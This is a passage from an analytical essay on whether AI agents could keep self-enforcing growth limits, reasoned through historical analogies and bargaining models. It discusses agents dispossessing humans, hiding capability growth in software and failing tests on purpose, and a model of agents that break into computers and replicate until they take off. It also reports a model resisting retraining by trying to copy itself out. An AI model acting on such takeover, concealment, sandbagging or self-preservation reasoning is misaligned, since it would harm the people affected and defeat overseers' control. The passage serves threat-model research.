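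Abraham Lincoln, elected president in 1860, promised to leave slavery alone where it existed but opposed its expansion. In Weingast's reading, he was asking slaveholders to give up their veto and trust him instead. Even if he kept his word, he could not bind the next president. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded, and the Civil War followed.

The pact had capped only one kind of growth. Neither section had agreed to limit its population or wealth, and the North's growing population eventually gave it the votes to stop maintaining the balance. Similarly, a cap on processors doesn't prevent agents from becoming more capable by improving their software.

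Weingast describes some of his arguments as tentative, and he fitted the theory to a single case whose outcome he knew. The theory does account for much of the timing of the sectional crises. Mittal and colleagues count four up to 1861, and three came when one side was about to gain an edge in the number of states. The fourth, in 1833, arose over tariffs.

### Fixed rules in changing conditions

If a limit is easy to change, the strongest member can change it as soon as it gets in the way. But if nobody can change it, it may stop suiting the parties it was meant to serve. Before the Constitution, the United States was governed by the Articles of Confederation, which required every state's consent for any amendment. In 1781 Congress asked for a 5 per cent duty on imports to secure its loans, and Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block it.

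The Constitution was easier to amend than the Articles of Confederation, and it gave Congress enough authority to settle many new problems without an amendment. The sectional compromises of 1820, 1833, 1850 and 1877 all changed the political rules through ordinary legislation. Mittal and colleagues credit this adaptability with much of the country's stability. They argue that every party able to wreck the system must prefer any new bargain to wrecking it.

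However, a later Congress can undo an earlier one's settlement. The line that divided the territories in 1820 lasted until Congress repealed it in 1854. The balance rule was never part of the Constitution, so Congress could extend it to new territory without an amendment, but could also abandon it by admitting one state. Few countries have managed this trade-off between flexibility and durability for long, as the short lives of democratic constitutions suggest, though *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* notes that replacing one can be sensible.

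The ten agents would face the same choice. Their cap of 100 processors each would do little to limit their computing power once a new processor could do the work of ten old ones. If changing the cap needed all ten votes, an agent that already had the new hardware could block the change. If it needed only six, then six agents could cut the other four to 50 processors each and divide the freed 200 among themselves.

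The balance of states fixed a proportion and let the amounts change, which suggests a partial solution. A rule that no agent may hold more than a tenth of the group's computing capacity would not become outdated as hardware improved. But it would not limit the group's total capacity, and the agents would still have to agree on how to measure capacity.

### Those outside the pact

The balance of free and slave states kept the peace among white Americans by guaranteeing slavery. Enslaved people could not vote, and the three-fifths clause counted them in a way that gave their enslavers extra seats in Congress. The pact did not depend on their consent. England's Jews were in a similar position, and Edward I expelled them in 1290 despite the charter of 1201.

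Being valuable to the powerful protected neither the enslaved nor the Jews. Slaveholders kept people in bondage because they lived off their labour. The barons wanted the Jews gone, and the Jews kept their rights only until someone offered the king more than they were worth to him.

The Civil War ended slavery, but the next stable settlement again excluded many of the people it governed. Mittal and Weingast date the return of self-enforcing democracy to the Compromise of 1877, and specify that it was "for white males". Having a vote does not guarantee a share of the benefits either. In the countries that Bidner and colleagues study, citizens help decide which member of the elite governs, but they gain little materially because they cannot make any leader serve them.

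### Humans outside a pact among agents

A growth limit among AI agents might leave humans out in the same way. Ten agents could hold one another to equal shares while together taking over land and electricity that people use. Humans can disrupt such a pact as long as they own the machines and run the power stations, so for now the agents would have to take humans into account. Whether that would remain true is a theoretical question, and the proposals for dealing with it are also theoretical.

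Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should give advanced AI systems a stake in peace with humans. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma. A company whose AI system shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the system has reason to resist, so each side does best by disabling the other first. Threatening to punish the system does little to deter it if it already expects the company to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off would not help either, because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it, and it would benefit the system only at humans' expense.

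There is some experimental evidence of resistance. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) cites tests of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. In one setting, the model tried to copy itself out in 35 to 80 per cent of cases when it had information about new training that conflicted with its values and researchers gave it an opportunity. Without that information, it tried in 0.5 per cent of cases.

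Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI system might then supply a cancer cure in return for computing power. Courts could enforce such deals, but not a promise by each side never to destroy the other, because no victim would be left to sue. Peace between them would have to be self-enforcing, with each side keeping it because it expected to gain more from future trade than from conflict.

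Whether the agents kept peace with humans would depend on how much humans had to offer. Suppose the agents could gain 20 once by seizing what humans own, or 3 a round by trading with them. Peace is the better choice if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, where δ is the weight the agents give to the next round relative to the current one. This requires a δ of at least 0.85. If human work loses most of its value and trade brings only 1 a round, δ must be at least 0.95. If the seized property also yields 2 a round from then on, more than trade would, the agents do better by taking it however patient they are.

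Salib and Goldstein reply that human work could keep its value for longer than many people expect. Because of comparative advantage, even an AI system that is better than people at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to them and concentrating on what it does best. Both sides benefit from this trade, but the agents might gain more by taking the land and energy that keep people alive.

Sekatskaya also favours a contract between humans and AI systems, partly because she thinks humans cannot indefinitely control systems that are faster and more intelligent than they are. But that argument counts against her proposal too, because an agent might accept the contract while it was weak and break it once humans could no longer respond.

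Humans could try to keep some leverage. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law could give AI systems rights and still let people turn them off if they follow due process. This arrangement faces both halves of Acemoglu's problem, because the agents have to trust human courts to restrain the use of the switch as long as humans hold it, and humans have to trust the agents if they give it up.

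Trade could still help by dividing the agents. An agent that earned most of its income from human customers would lose heavily if the other agents dispossessed those customers, so it would have reason to resist. But the others could offer it a share of the proceeds, as the barons did with Edward I.

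## Have human groups limited their own growth without an outside enforcer?

Villages, navies and businesses have all agreed to limit their own growth, as the free and slave states of the US did for half a century. Some of these agreements lasted hundreds of years and others a few months. Governments were rarely completely absent, so we also need to check what role they played in each case.

### Cows on a shared pasture

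Törbel is a village in the Swiss Alps where households own their hay meadows privately but share the high summer pasture. Any household would gain by sending up another cow, because the whole village would share the loss of grass. The villagers therefore agreed that a household could send up only as many cows as it could feed through the winter. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom traces this rule back to at least 1517 in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

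Breaches were easy to see. The cows went up together, and the villagers counted them immediately because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. A village official could fine a household that sent too many. He had a reason to check, because he kept half the fine.

A Törbel family also couldn't get around the rule by splitting into two households, as an agent can when copying itself gives it a second allowance. The two households had no more hay between them than before, so they could send up no more cows. The villagers barred non-citizens' livestock too. However, the rule didn't make households equal, since a family with larger meadows could keep a larger herd.

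Agrarian Trust's *Ostrom's Eight Design Principles for a Successfully Managed Commons* dates common management in Törbel to the fifteenth century, before Switzerland became a federal state in 1848. The federal state later legally recognised village associations of this kind. It didn't monitor how many cows villagers grazed, but they could turn to it to defend their title to the pasture.

### Ostrom's principles and their test

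Ostrom compared Törbel with other long-lived commons and found that they had few specific rules in common, so she drew out eight more general design principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these principles against 91 later studies of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. It scored each study from 1 (strongly against the principles) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the average was 3.73.

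They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures where they could, and split three of the principles in two. The table shows how many of the successes and failures met each principle. The totals differ because many case descriptions didn't cover some of the principles.

| Principle | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
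| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
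| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| The state accepts the users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Smaller groups nested in larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Results depended heavily on whom the guards answered to. In one Nepalese forest, households hired, paid and supervised two guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards and users had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. This supports Hurwicz's view that a group can watch its own guards.

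States tolerated nearly all the successes, but also most of the failures. Toleration is much weaker than enforcement, since officials only have to leave the users' rules alone. Some communities relied on the state for more than toleration. Irrigation communities in northern New Mexico, for example, took their disputes with one another to outside courts, and court agreements more than a century old still determine how they share water.

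Penalties that rise with the offence are also gentler than the threat in the two-agent model, where one breach ends cooperation for good. A small fine lets a group correct a careless member without losing the benefits of restraint.

These figures show an association, and the cause may run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian community forests in which those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were already declining. Cox and colleagues also relied on each original author's judgement of success. Their cases were all local communities, so they could not say whether the principles hold for much larger groups.

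### Battleships and cruisers

Sovereign states have no government above them, so arms treaties are a cleaner test of self-enforcement. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new fleets. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) and scrap many they already had. Five powers signed a treaty in Washington in February 1922.

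*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the official American printing of the treaty, lists the caps on capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The American, British and Japanese caps were in the ratio 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

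Each power had to tell the others the size of any replacement ship and when it authorised the ship, laid the keel and finished building. The treaty provided no inspectors and named no penalty. But a battleship took years to build, and a rival that noticed one could start building too. According to a 2010 history from the U.S. Naval Institute, President Warren Harding had this threat in mind before the talks began. He told Hughes that if patience failed, they would tell the other powers "it's a race".

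Any party could leave at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice, which gave the others time to prepare. Its departure would end the treaty for all five, just as one agent's exit ends restraint for both in the two-agent model.

Japan accepted the smaller fleet as part of a wider bargain in which the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands. An American fleet sailing to fight Japan would therefore arrive with less support, so Japan's fleet, at three-fifths the size of America's, was at less of a disadvantage near home than the ratio alone implies.

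The powers then competed in ships that the treaty limited only loosely. The treaty restricted cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their number. American admirals asked for more cruisers, longer-range submarines and more carrier aircraft. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to cap the smaller ships and failed, partly because the British and Americans could not agree about cruisers. The three main powers did not agree on a limit for heavy cruisers until 1930, when they met in London and settled on 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

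The treaty's limit on battleships helped push naval growth into aircraft carriers, which proved more important. The treaty capped carriers too, but generously. According to a U.S. Navy history, the powers had used up most of their battleship tonnage but very little of their carrier tonnage. Each could also convert two capital ships otherwise due to be scrapped into large carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

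In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, defended the London Naval Treaty by arguing that Japan would lose an arms race. A self-enforcing limit should work this way, with each party accepting it out of self-interest. But many of his admirals disagreed. Soon after Hamaguchi won approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he later died. Over the next few years, the treaty's opponents drove its supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

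Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and demanded a fleet as large as those of the United States and Britain. They refused, and Japan's delegates walked out of the last conference on 15 January 1936. The Washington caps expired at the end of that year, a little over thirteen years after they took effect. The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement, but the encyclopedia entry *London Naval Treaties* describes it as powerless because Japan, Germany and Italy had not agreed to it.

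The threat of an American response had not weakened. American and British leaders still expected to win a naval arms race, which was one reason they saw little need to satisfy Japan. But different people now made the decisions in Tokyo, and governments no longer saw restraint as good for their economies. In the 1920s they had thought that spending less on warships would help, but by the mid-1930s they thought that spending more would.

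Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued in the late 1920s that money limited navies more than treaties did. The rivalry over cruisers suggests otherwise, because it implies that the powers would have built more battleships if the treaties had allowed it. But the end of the treaties partly supports him, because the caps did not outlast the wish to save money. Money and treaties probably both mattered, and their effects cannot be separated from one case.

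### Firms that agree to sell less

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to limit competition, often by selling less to raise prices. Each member accepts a cap on its output, or keeps to its own region or customers. No court will help a member whose partners cheat. The United States and the European Union also prosecute cartels, so a cartel that lasts there does so despite the efforts of an outside enforcer.

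Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, set out a standard condition for a cartel to hold. Suppose n equal firms share a profit of Π in each round. A cheat can undercut the others and take the whole of Π once, after which competition leaves nobody any profit. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

(Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π,

which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, where δ is again the weight on the next round. Two firms need a δ of 0.5, ten need 0.9 and twenty need 0.95. Each new member makes everyone's share smaller without making cheating less profitable.

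Cartels last longer than many economists once expected. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels had about seven members on average and lasted a mean of 8.1 years, with a median of 7 and a range of 1 to 29. In the earlier samples collected in their 2006 survey, average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, but the highest average came from Japanese export cartels that their government actively supported.

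Members put a lot of effort into watching one another. In about four-fifths of the 81 cartels, they exchanged sales figures to do this. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, firms reported their sales every month and added them up at the end of the year. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from one that had sold less than its own.

A third of the 81 cartels had agreed to compensate members in this way. In the basic version of Levenstein and Suslow's statistical model, these cartels were about one-seventh as likely as the others to break up from within in any given year. Cartels whose members had retaliated against a cheat were about four times as likely to break up from within, though this estimate was smaller and less certain in some versions of the model.

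Threats may still be useful. A threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out, so retaliation shows up mainly in cartels that are already in trouble. But the results suggest that successful groups plan for small breaches and settle them without much loss.

Levenstein and Suslow could explain why 79 of the 81 cartels ended. Antitrust authorities broke up 49 after investigations or complaints from customers. In 17 cases a member confessed, hoping for leniency, in 7 outside producers took too much of the market, and in 6 cheating was the main cause.

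Firms confessed partly for business reasons. The French company Rhône-Poulenc reported its cartel in methionine, a feed additive, after a growing rival outside the cartel had made it ineffective. It didn't report another of its cartels, whose two members controlled their entire market. Impatience also mattered, because a firm that may not survive the year gives little weight to future profits. A cartel with a member whose earnings could not cover its interest payments was more than three times as likely to break up from within.

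New competitors were often a bigger problem for cartels than cheating. In the 2006 survey's case studies of nineteen industries, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartel episodes, bargaining problems about a quarter, and cheating less than a tenth. The vitamin B6 cartel, for example, gave up in 1994, after Chinese producers increased their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. In larger statistical studies, however, cheating and internal disagreement together account for between 24 and 59 per cent of failures, so the ranking depends on how researchers sort the causes.

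Some groups learned from failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for about ten years with little success before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894. The cartel they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years.

### The failures nobody recorded

All of this evidence probably makes self-imposed limits look more durable than they are. According to Global Geneva's *Törbel*, the anthropologist Robert Netting, whose research Ostrom drew on, could reconstruct Törbel's history because the village had kept careful records for 350 years. A village that ruined its pasture in a decade would have left far fewer records to study. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) acknowledged that many communities fail to prevent overuse.

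Missing the groups that failed can greatly inflate the average time that limits last. Suppose 100 groups agree to limits, 80 give up after six months and leave no trace, and the other 20 keep their limits for ten years. A historian who finds only those 20 will report an average of ten years, but the true average is 2.4 years.

The review by Cox and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it includes many failures, though even those involved communities that interested a researcher. The cartel samples are biased differently because they come mostly from prosecutions. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that, by most estimates, authorities uncover between 10 and 33 per cent of cartels. The measured average duration could be too long, because very short cartels may disappear before anyone notices them, or too short, because the most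 skilful may never be caught.

One well-documented village is enough to show that such limits are possible, even with selection bias in the human record. But because of that bias, we can't use the record to estimate reliably how likely a new group is to succeed.

### From cows and ships to software

Most of the lasting arrangements capped something that members could count themselves, and the members did the counting. They kept newcomers out or brought them into the agreement, and they had ways to deal with small breaches. How much this would help a population of AI agents is theoretical, although researchers have begun to try similar rules in simulated fisheries run by language models.

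Compensation should work well among AI agents too. If an agent used 150 processors this month when its cap was 100, it could run on 50 next month and lend the rest to the others. Software can keep such accounts with less effort than the citric acid producers could, as long as the agents trust the meter.

AI agents could count processors and power stations, which are bulky like battleships, but copies of a program would be harder to count. The agents would therefore probably cap hardware and compete in software, as the navies capped battleships and competed in cruisers.

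Keeping newcomers out would also be harder, because members can create them. Agents could adapt Törbel's rule by tying each agent's allowance of processors to the electricity it supplies to the group. An agent and its copy would then have the same total allowance as the agent had alone. But an agent that acquired more power stations would be entitled to more processors, just as a family with more meadows could keep more cows.

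Some of Ostrom's critics think her principles miss the main reason commons last. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in 1992 that her successful cases were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". Törbel's families had to live beside one another for generations and could not easily take their cows elsewhere. An agent that keeps copies of itself on machines outside the group is much less vulnerable to the other members.

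In two of the three kinds of case, the human groups also had a protection that the agents would lack. The Swiss state did not enforce the limit on cows, but it did stop a family that wanted more grass from seizing the pasture. Even a government that prosecutes cartels prevents one member from seizing another's factory. In Hurwicz's terms, the state removed some of the most dangerous moves from the true game. The navies had no such protection, and their limits lasted thirteen years.

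The navies at least had time to respond, because building a fleet took longer than the two years' notice. An agent that could double its numbers in an afternoon might outgrow the others before they learned it had departed from the agreement.

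## Why is growth harder to limit than other conduct?

An agent that breaks a growth limit gains the means to resist punishment. The longer the others delay, the stronger it gets, until they can no longer punish it. Breaking most other rules doesn't make the offender harder to punish. A family in Törbel that sent an extra cow to the shared pasture gained some cheese, but the village official could fine it as easily in September as in June.

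### The time left to respond

Suppose ten agents each stay at size 1, where size is whatever the cap covers, and then one of them starts doubling. Assume for simplicity that power is proportional to size, so the other nine can force the offender back only while their combined size is greater. The offender reaches size 8 after three doublings and matches the other nine after about 3.2 (log₂ 9). They therefore have about 95 days to act if it doubles every 30 days, but only about 3.2 days if it doubles every day.

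They have less time if fewer of them act.

| Agents who act together | Doublings before the offender matches them | Time if it doubles every 30 days | Time if it doubles every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.2 | 95 days | 3.2 days |
| 6 | 2.6 | 78 days | 2.6 days |
| 3 | 1.6 | 48 days | 1.6 days |
| 99, in a population of 100 | 6.6 | 199 days | 6.6 days |

If an offender bribes six of the nine other agents to stay out, the remaining three have half as long to stop it. A population ten times as large has only about twice as long to stop an offender, and it may need much of that time to organise itself.

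The agents also lose time before they notice the breach. Suppose they publish their processor counts once a month. An offender that doubles every 30 days could reach size 2 before the next figures appear, which leaves the other nine about 65 days to act before it overtakes them. One that doubles every day would overtake them weeks before the figures appear. The agents need to check one another much more often than any of them could double.

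An agent could double every day only with enough spare hardware. In a closed pool of 1,000 processors, an agent with 100 could double three times only by taking 700 from the others, who would soon notice. To keep doubling quickly for long, it would need machines outside the pool or software improvements that require no extra machines.

The nine could respond by growing too. If they start when the offender has reached size 4 and double at the same rate, they keep their advantage of 9 to 4. But the whole population is then growing as fast as the offender, so they have protected themselves by giving up the limit.

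Power may not be proportional to size. If defeating an agent takes a group twice its size, the other nine can act only until the offender reaches 4.5 times its starting size. At a 30-day doubling time, that gives them 65 days instead of 95. They have longer if the offender still depends on them for electricity or trade.

The nine other agents have the best odds of stopping the offender when its breach is small and seems least worth a fight. At size 1.1 it has barely broken the rule, and each of the nine may hope that another will deal with it. By the time it reaches size 8, they all recognise the danger, but the fight would be nearly even.

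In the earlier two-agent game, the threat of ending cooperation worked because the victim of a breach could always carry it out. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers for whom such a threat fails. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings can't restrain them, however much they value the future, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. An agent that grows large enough to eliminate the others likewise has little to fear from their future behaviour.

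### Attacking before the balance shifts

Agents that understand this may act before a breach. If one agent is likely to outgrow the rest, the others have a reason to attack it while they still can. Fearon calls this a commitment problem because the growing agent, like Acemoglu's ruler, can't make a binding promise not to use its power.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when a party that is losing strength does better by attacking. In his model, two parties divide an income of 1 in every round. Either can start a war, which destroys a share d of all the income and gives the rest to the winner. The growing party would win with probability p now and p + Δ from the next round onwards.

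Attacking now gives the weakening party an average of (1 − p)(1 − d) a round. If it waits, it must later leave the growing party at least what that party could expect from a war, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d). Even if the weakening party receives the whole income this round, one round hardly matters to patient parties. It therefore attacks if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d),

which simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d.

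Powell also gives a general form that covers coups and civil wars as well as wars between states:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the growing and weakening parties could each secure by fighting at time t, B is the value of all present and future income, and δ is again the weight on the next round. Bargaining breaks down when the increase in the growing party's power (the left side) is larger than what the two would save by not fighting (the right side).

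Suppose that nine of the ten agents act as one, that war destroys a fifth of everything, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined size. Powell's condition then holds only if Δ is more than 0.25. If the tenth agent grows from size 1 to size 8, its chance of winning rises from 0.10 to 0.47. If it could grow that much between consecutive rounds of bargaining, the nine would do better to attack immediately. If the agents could renegotiate after each doubling, its chance would never rise by more than about 0.17 between rounds, and the condition would never hold.

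Slow growth may therefore make war less likely but the limit harder to enforce. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which a state whose power grows smoothly with its territory makes a series of small demands, and its rival accepts every one because no single demand is worth a war. Agents could give way to a slowly growing member in the same way until it dominated them. In that model, however, a sudden jump in power can cause a war, and the jump can be quite small if the parties are patient enough.

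A weakening state may start a war even if neither side has misjudged the other. Fearon points out that it may not even expect to be attacked, but fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. He cites German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to use its new strength in the Balkans, but Austria would have had no way to enforce that promise once the army was larger. He doesn't think this worry caused the First World War by itself, but it made Germany more willing to risk war.

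There is less statistical evidence for the theory than its popularity suggests. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, says the strongest evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expected to lose power made their policies harder to reverse. He warns that this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak, as they would be among agents with no external enforcer. He also notes that the existing models have only two actors.

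### What a credible cap could change

An agent whose growth frightens others can reassure them by giving up some of it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, adds this option to the standard model by letting two states bargain over their future military strength as well as territory. He proves that they then never go to war, however large or fast the expected shift in power would have been. A state that hands over or destroys weapons can't use them later, so its rival doesn't have to trust it. In Powell's terms, a credible cap on growth keeps Δ, the expected shift in power, close to zero.

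An ambitious agent has a selfish reason to accept a limit, because staying small protects it from attack. Chadefaux finds leaders who reasoned this way. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held the navy he was rebuilding to two-thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a British attack. Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, and in 1772 Russia, Austria and Prussia restored the balance by each taking part of Poland.

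France and Germany later tried to control the inputs to military power. In 1951 they and their partners put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority, which could fine members but could not collect the fines by force. Chadefaux argues that its monitoring was still useful, because a country that secretly prepared for war would have revealed its intentions early. Agents could similarly share control of their electricity supply without appointing anyone strong enough to rule them.

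He explains that his proof depends on assumptions that often fail. A state can surrender ships but not knowledge or experience. Some forms of power come in large steps, like a first nuclear weapon, so a country can't give up just enough to satisfy its rival. A country can also turn wealth into power, and one such as China might not slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. This last problem would be especially severe for the ten agents, because the processors that make an agent dangerous also earn its income.

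Concessions are riskier when an agent has several rivals, because shrinking to reassure one makes it weaker against all the others. In Chadefaux's three-party model, this can make war the better choice. A cap that applies to all ten agents at once avoids this problem among them, but still leaves them weaker against outsiders.

Even a perfect cap leaves one motive for attack, the advantage of striking first. Suppose two equal agents would share everything evenly, but whichever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. If war destroys a fifth of the total, attacking is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the total to each agent, compared with 0.5 for peace. They can't both get at least 0.52, so no peaceful division is self-enforcing. Fearon suspects that such extreme cases are rare among states. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking, yet they had lived at peace with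 the same weapons for years. Nobody knows how large the advantage would be between agents that can attack each other's software.

### Growth that others cannot see

Agents with capped hardware would probably turn to software, as the navies turned to cruisers, but they could also collect better data or win allies. The table gives a rough, theoretical account of what other agents could observe.

| Form of growth | What it leaves for others to observe | How well it reveals the growth |
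|---|---|---|
| More processors or power stations | Buildings, machines and electricity use | Well, if others can inspect the sites |
| More running copies | The processors and memory they occupy | Well for total use, less well for the number of copies |
| Stored copies | Files on a disk | Poorly |
| Better algorithms | More work from the same hardware | Only through tests, which an agent can fail on purpose |
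| New data and skills | Changes to files and notes | Poorly |
| Allies | Messages and joint action | Poorly, until they act together |

Research on today's systems supports some of these judgements. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes that copying a model's file exactly takes few resources, but running a large model takes so much computing power that its secret spread would currently be easy to detect. Better hardware and algorithms could change that. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found that agents built with the OpenClaw software stored what they kept from their time on Moltbook in six forms, including logs, program code and the files that define their personalities. This made changes in the agents much harder to monitor.

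A cap on hardware can slow an agent's growth and still make it more dangerous, because the remaining growth is in software, which a hardware meter doesn't measure. Suppose an agent's capability is its hardware multiplied by its efficiency, and each doubles every 60 days, so that capability doubles every 30. If a cap then fixes its hardware at 100 processors, the agent can move all its effort into software. Suppose its efficiency then doubles every 40 days. If the other nine agents started with the same capability and haven't grown, it matches their combined capability after 127 days instead of the 95 it would have taken without the cap, but its meter still shows 100 processors. These rates are invented, and an agent with a fixed supply of processors might soon run out of improvements to find.

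Software gains between generations of AI models have been rapid. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone in its tests had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had quickened. But companies were free to use more hardware for each successive model, so this trend doesn't show how fast one agent could improve under a cap.

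Chadefaux partly addresses the problem of hidden improvements. He argues that skills and knowledge mostly multiply material strength, so a party can offset them by giving up material. For example, an agent that had doubled its efficiency could drop to 50 processors. But the others would have to know about the improvement, and the agent would have a strong incentive to understate it.

Hidden strength can also cause a fight that neither side would otherwise choose. Before its 1904 war with Japan, Russia refused to compromise because its leaders were almost certain they could win. Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and a full explanation would have shown them how to prepare. An agent with a better algorithm would have the same problem, since proving that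 the algorithm worked might let the others copy it.

Alliances can shift power fastest. Suppose an offender of size 4 faces nine agents of size 1, with a 4 in 13 chance of winning. If four of them change sides, its chance rises to 8 in 13 even though no agent has grown. A rule that measured each agent separately would not cover this change. A rule that treated close allies as a single agent would cover it, but the members would have to decide which alliances were close enough to count.

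### When a population becomes large enough to take off

So far each doubling has added the same power per copy. Copies that work together may also become better at acquiring resources, so growth could start suddenly once there are enough of them. In *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026), Crawley and Tanaka modelled this for agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents.

In the model, N is the number of active agents, whether another agent launched them or recruited them when they were already running. In each period of length τ, the agents try to add more. A successful attempt adds an average of κ new agents for each agent involved. Over the same period, the population loses a share μ of its members to shutdowns, spent budgets or lost access.

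If every agent works alone and succeeds with probability q, the population changes according to

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. The number of agents doesn't affect this condition, because additions and losses both increase in proportion to the population.

If all the agents collaborate on one attempt, their chance of success depends on how many they are. Writing it as p(N) gives

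τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching set of possible steps. Searching more deeply removes a steady fraction of the remaining failures but needs exponentially more work, which a larger group can share. This leads to

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β),

where p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of N_ref agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. The population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which they call p_crit. The size at which this happens is

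N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β).

The population shrinks below that size and grows without further help above it. Ecologists call the same pattern in animals a strong Allee effect.

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time, but growth requires 20 per cent. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent. Even so, a population of more than about 463 agents would succeed often enough to grow. The next table shows how changing one number in the example affects the result.

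| Change to the example | Population needed for takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| The 16 tested agents succeed 15 per cent of the time | about 90 |
| Growth needs a success rate of 25 per cent | about 2,930 |
| Collaboration helps less (β = 0.025) | about 1,780 |
| Collaboration helps more (β = 0.069) | about 88 |

Limiting each agent to 50 copies might not prevent takeoff, because ten agents could still have 500 copies between them, and that could be enough if they all collaborated. Better software would also reduce the number of copies needed, so a total that was safe for one generation of agents might be too high for the next.

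The model also gives some support to mutual policing. If the other agents shut down a larger share of an offender's copies, μ and the threshold both rise. Raising μ by a quarter gives the threshold of 2,930 in the table. A small breach would then die out without anyone having to defeat the offender outright. But Crawley and Tanaka hold μ constant. If a larger population could resist shutdown, μ would fall as the population grew, and takeoff would be easier than their formula implies.

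Other assumptions might make takeoff harder. In the model, agents never run out of computers to break into, and a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka also try versions in which large groups work together less well. If a bottleneck limits the group's useful work, the threshold in their example rises to about 550. In that version, when β is below about 0.026, there is no threshold and every population shrinks. If crowding makes large groups less productive, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

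Crawley and Tanaka have very little data for choosing between these versions. The values of β in the last two rows of the table are the lowest and highest that they fitted to published results on exploiting known software flaws. Those results cover only groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, and many other curves would fit three points. OpenAI, however, has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem. Exploiting software flaws also differs from adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and say that it can't show whether any existing population is near a threshold. They recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually and measure how the agents' abilities change. A self-governing population could do the same by capping its rate of growth, if it stopped before reaching the threshold.

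### Can agents copy themselves?

Recent tests suggest that agents' ability to copy themselves is real but uneven. UK AISI's results from the third quarter of 2025 showed several necessary skills improving, though only in controlled and simplified settings. The institute tests the skills separately, so passing every test wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself from start to finish.

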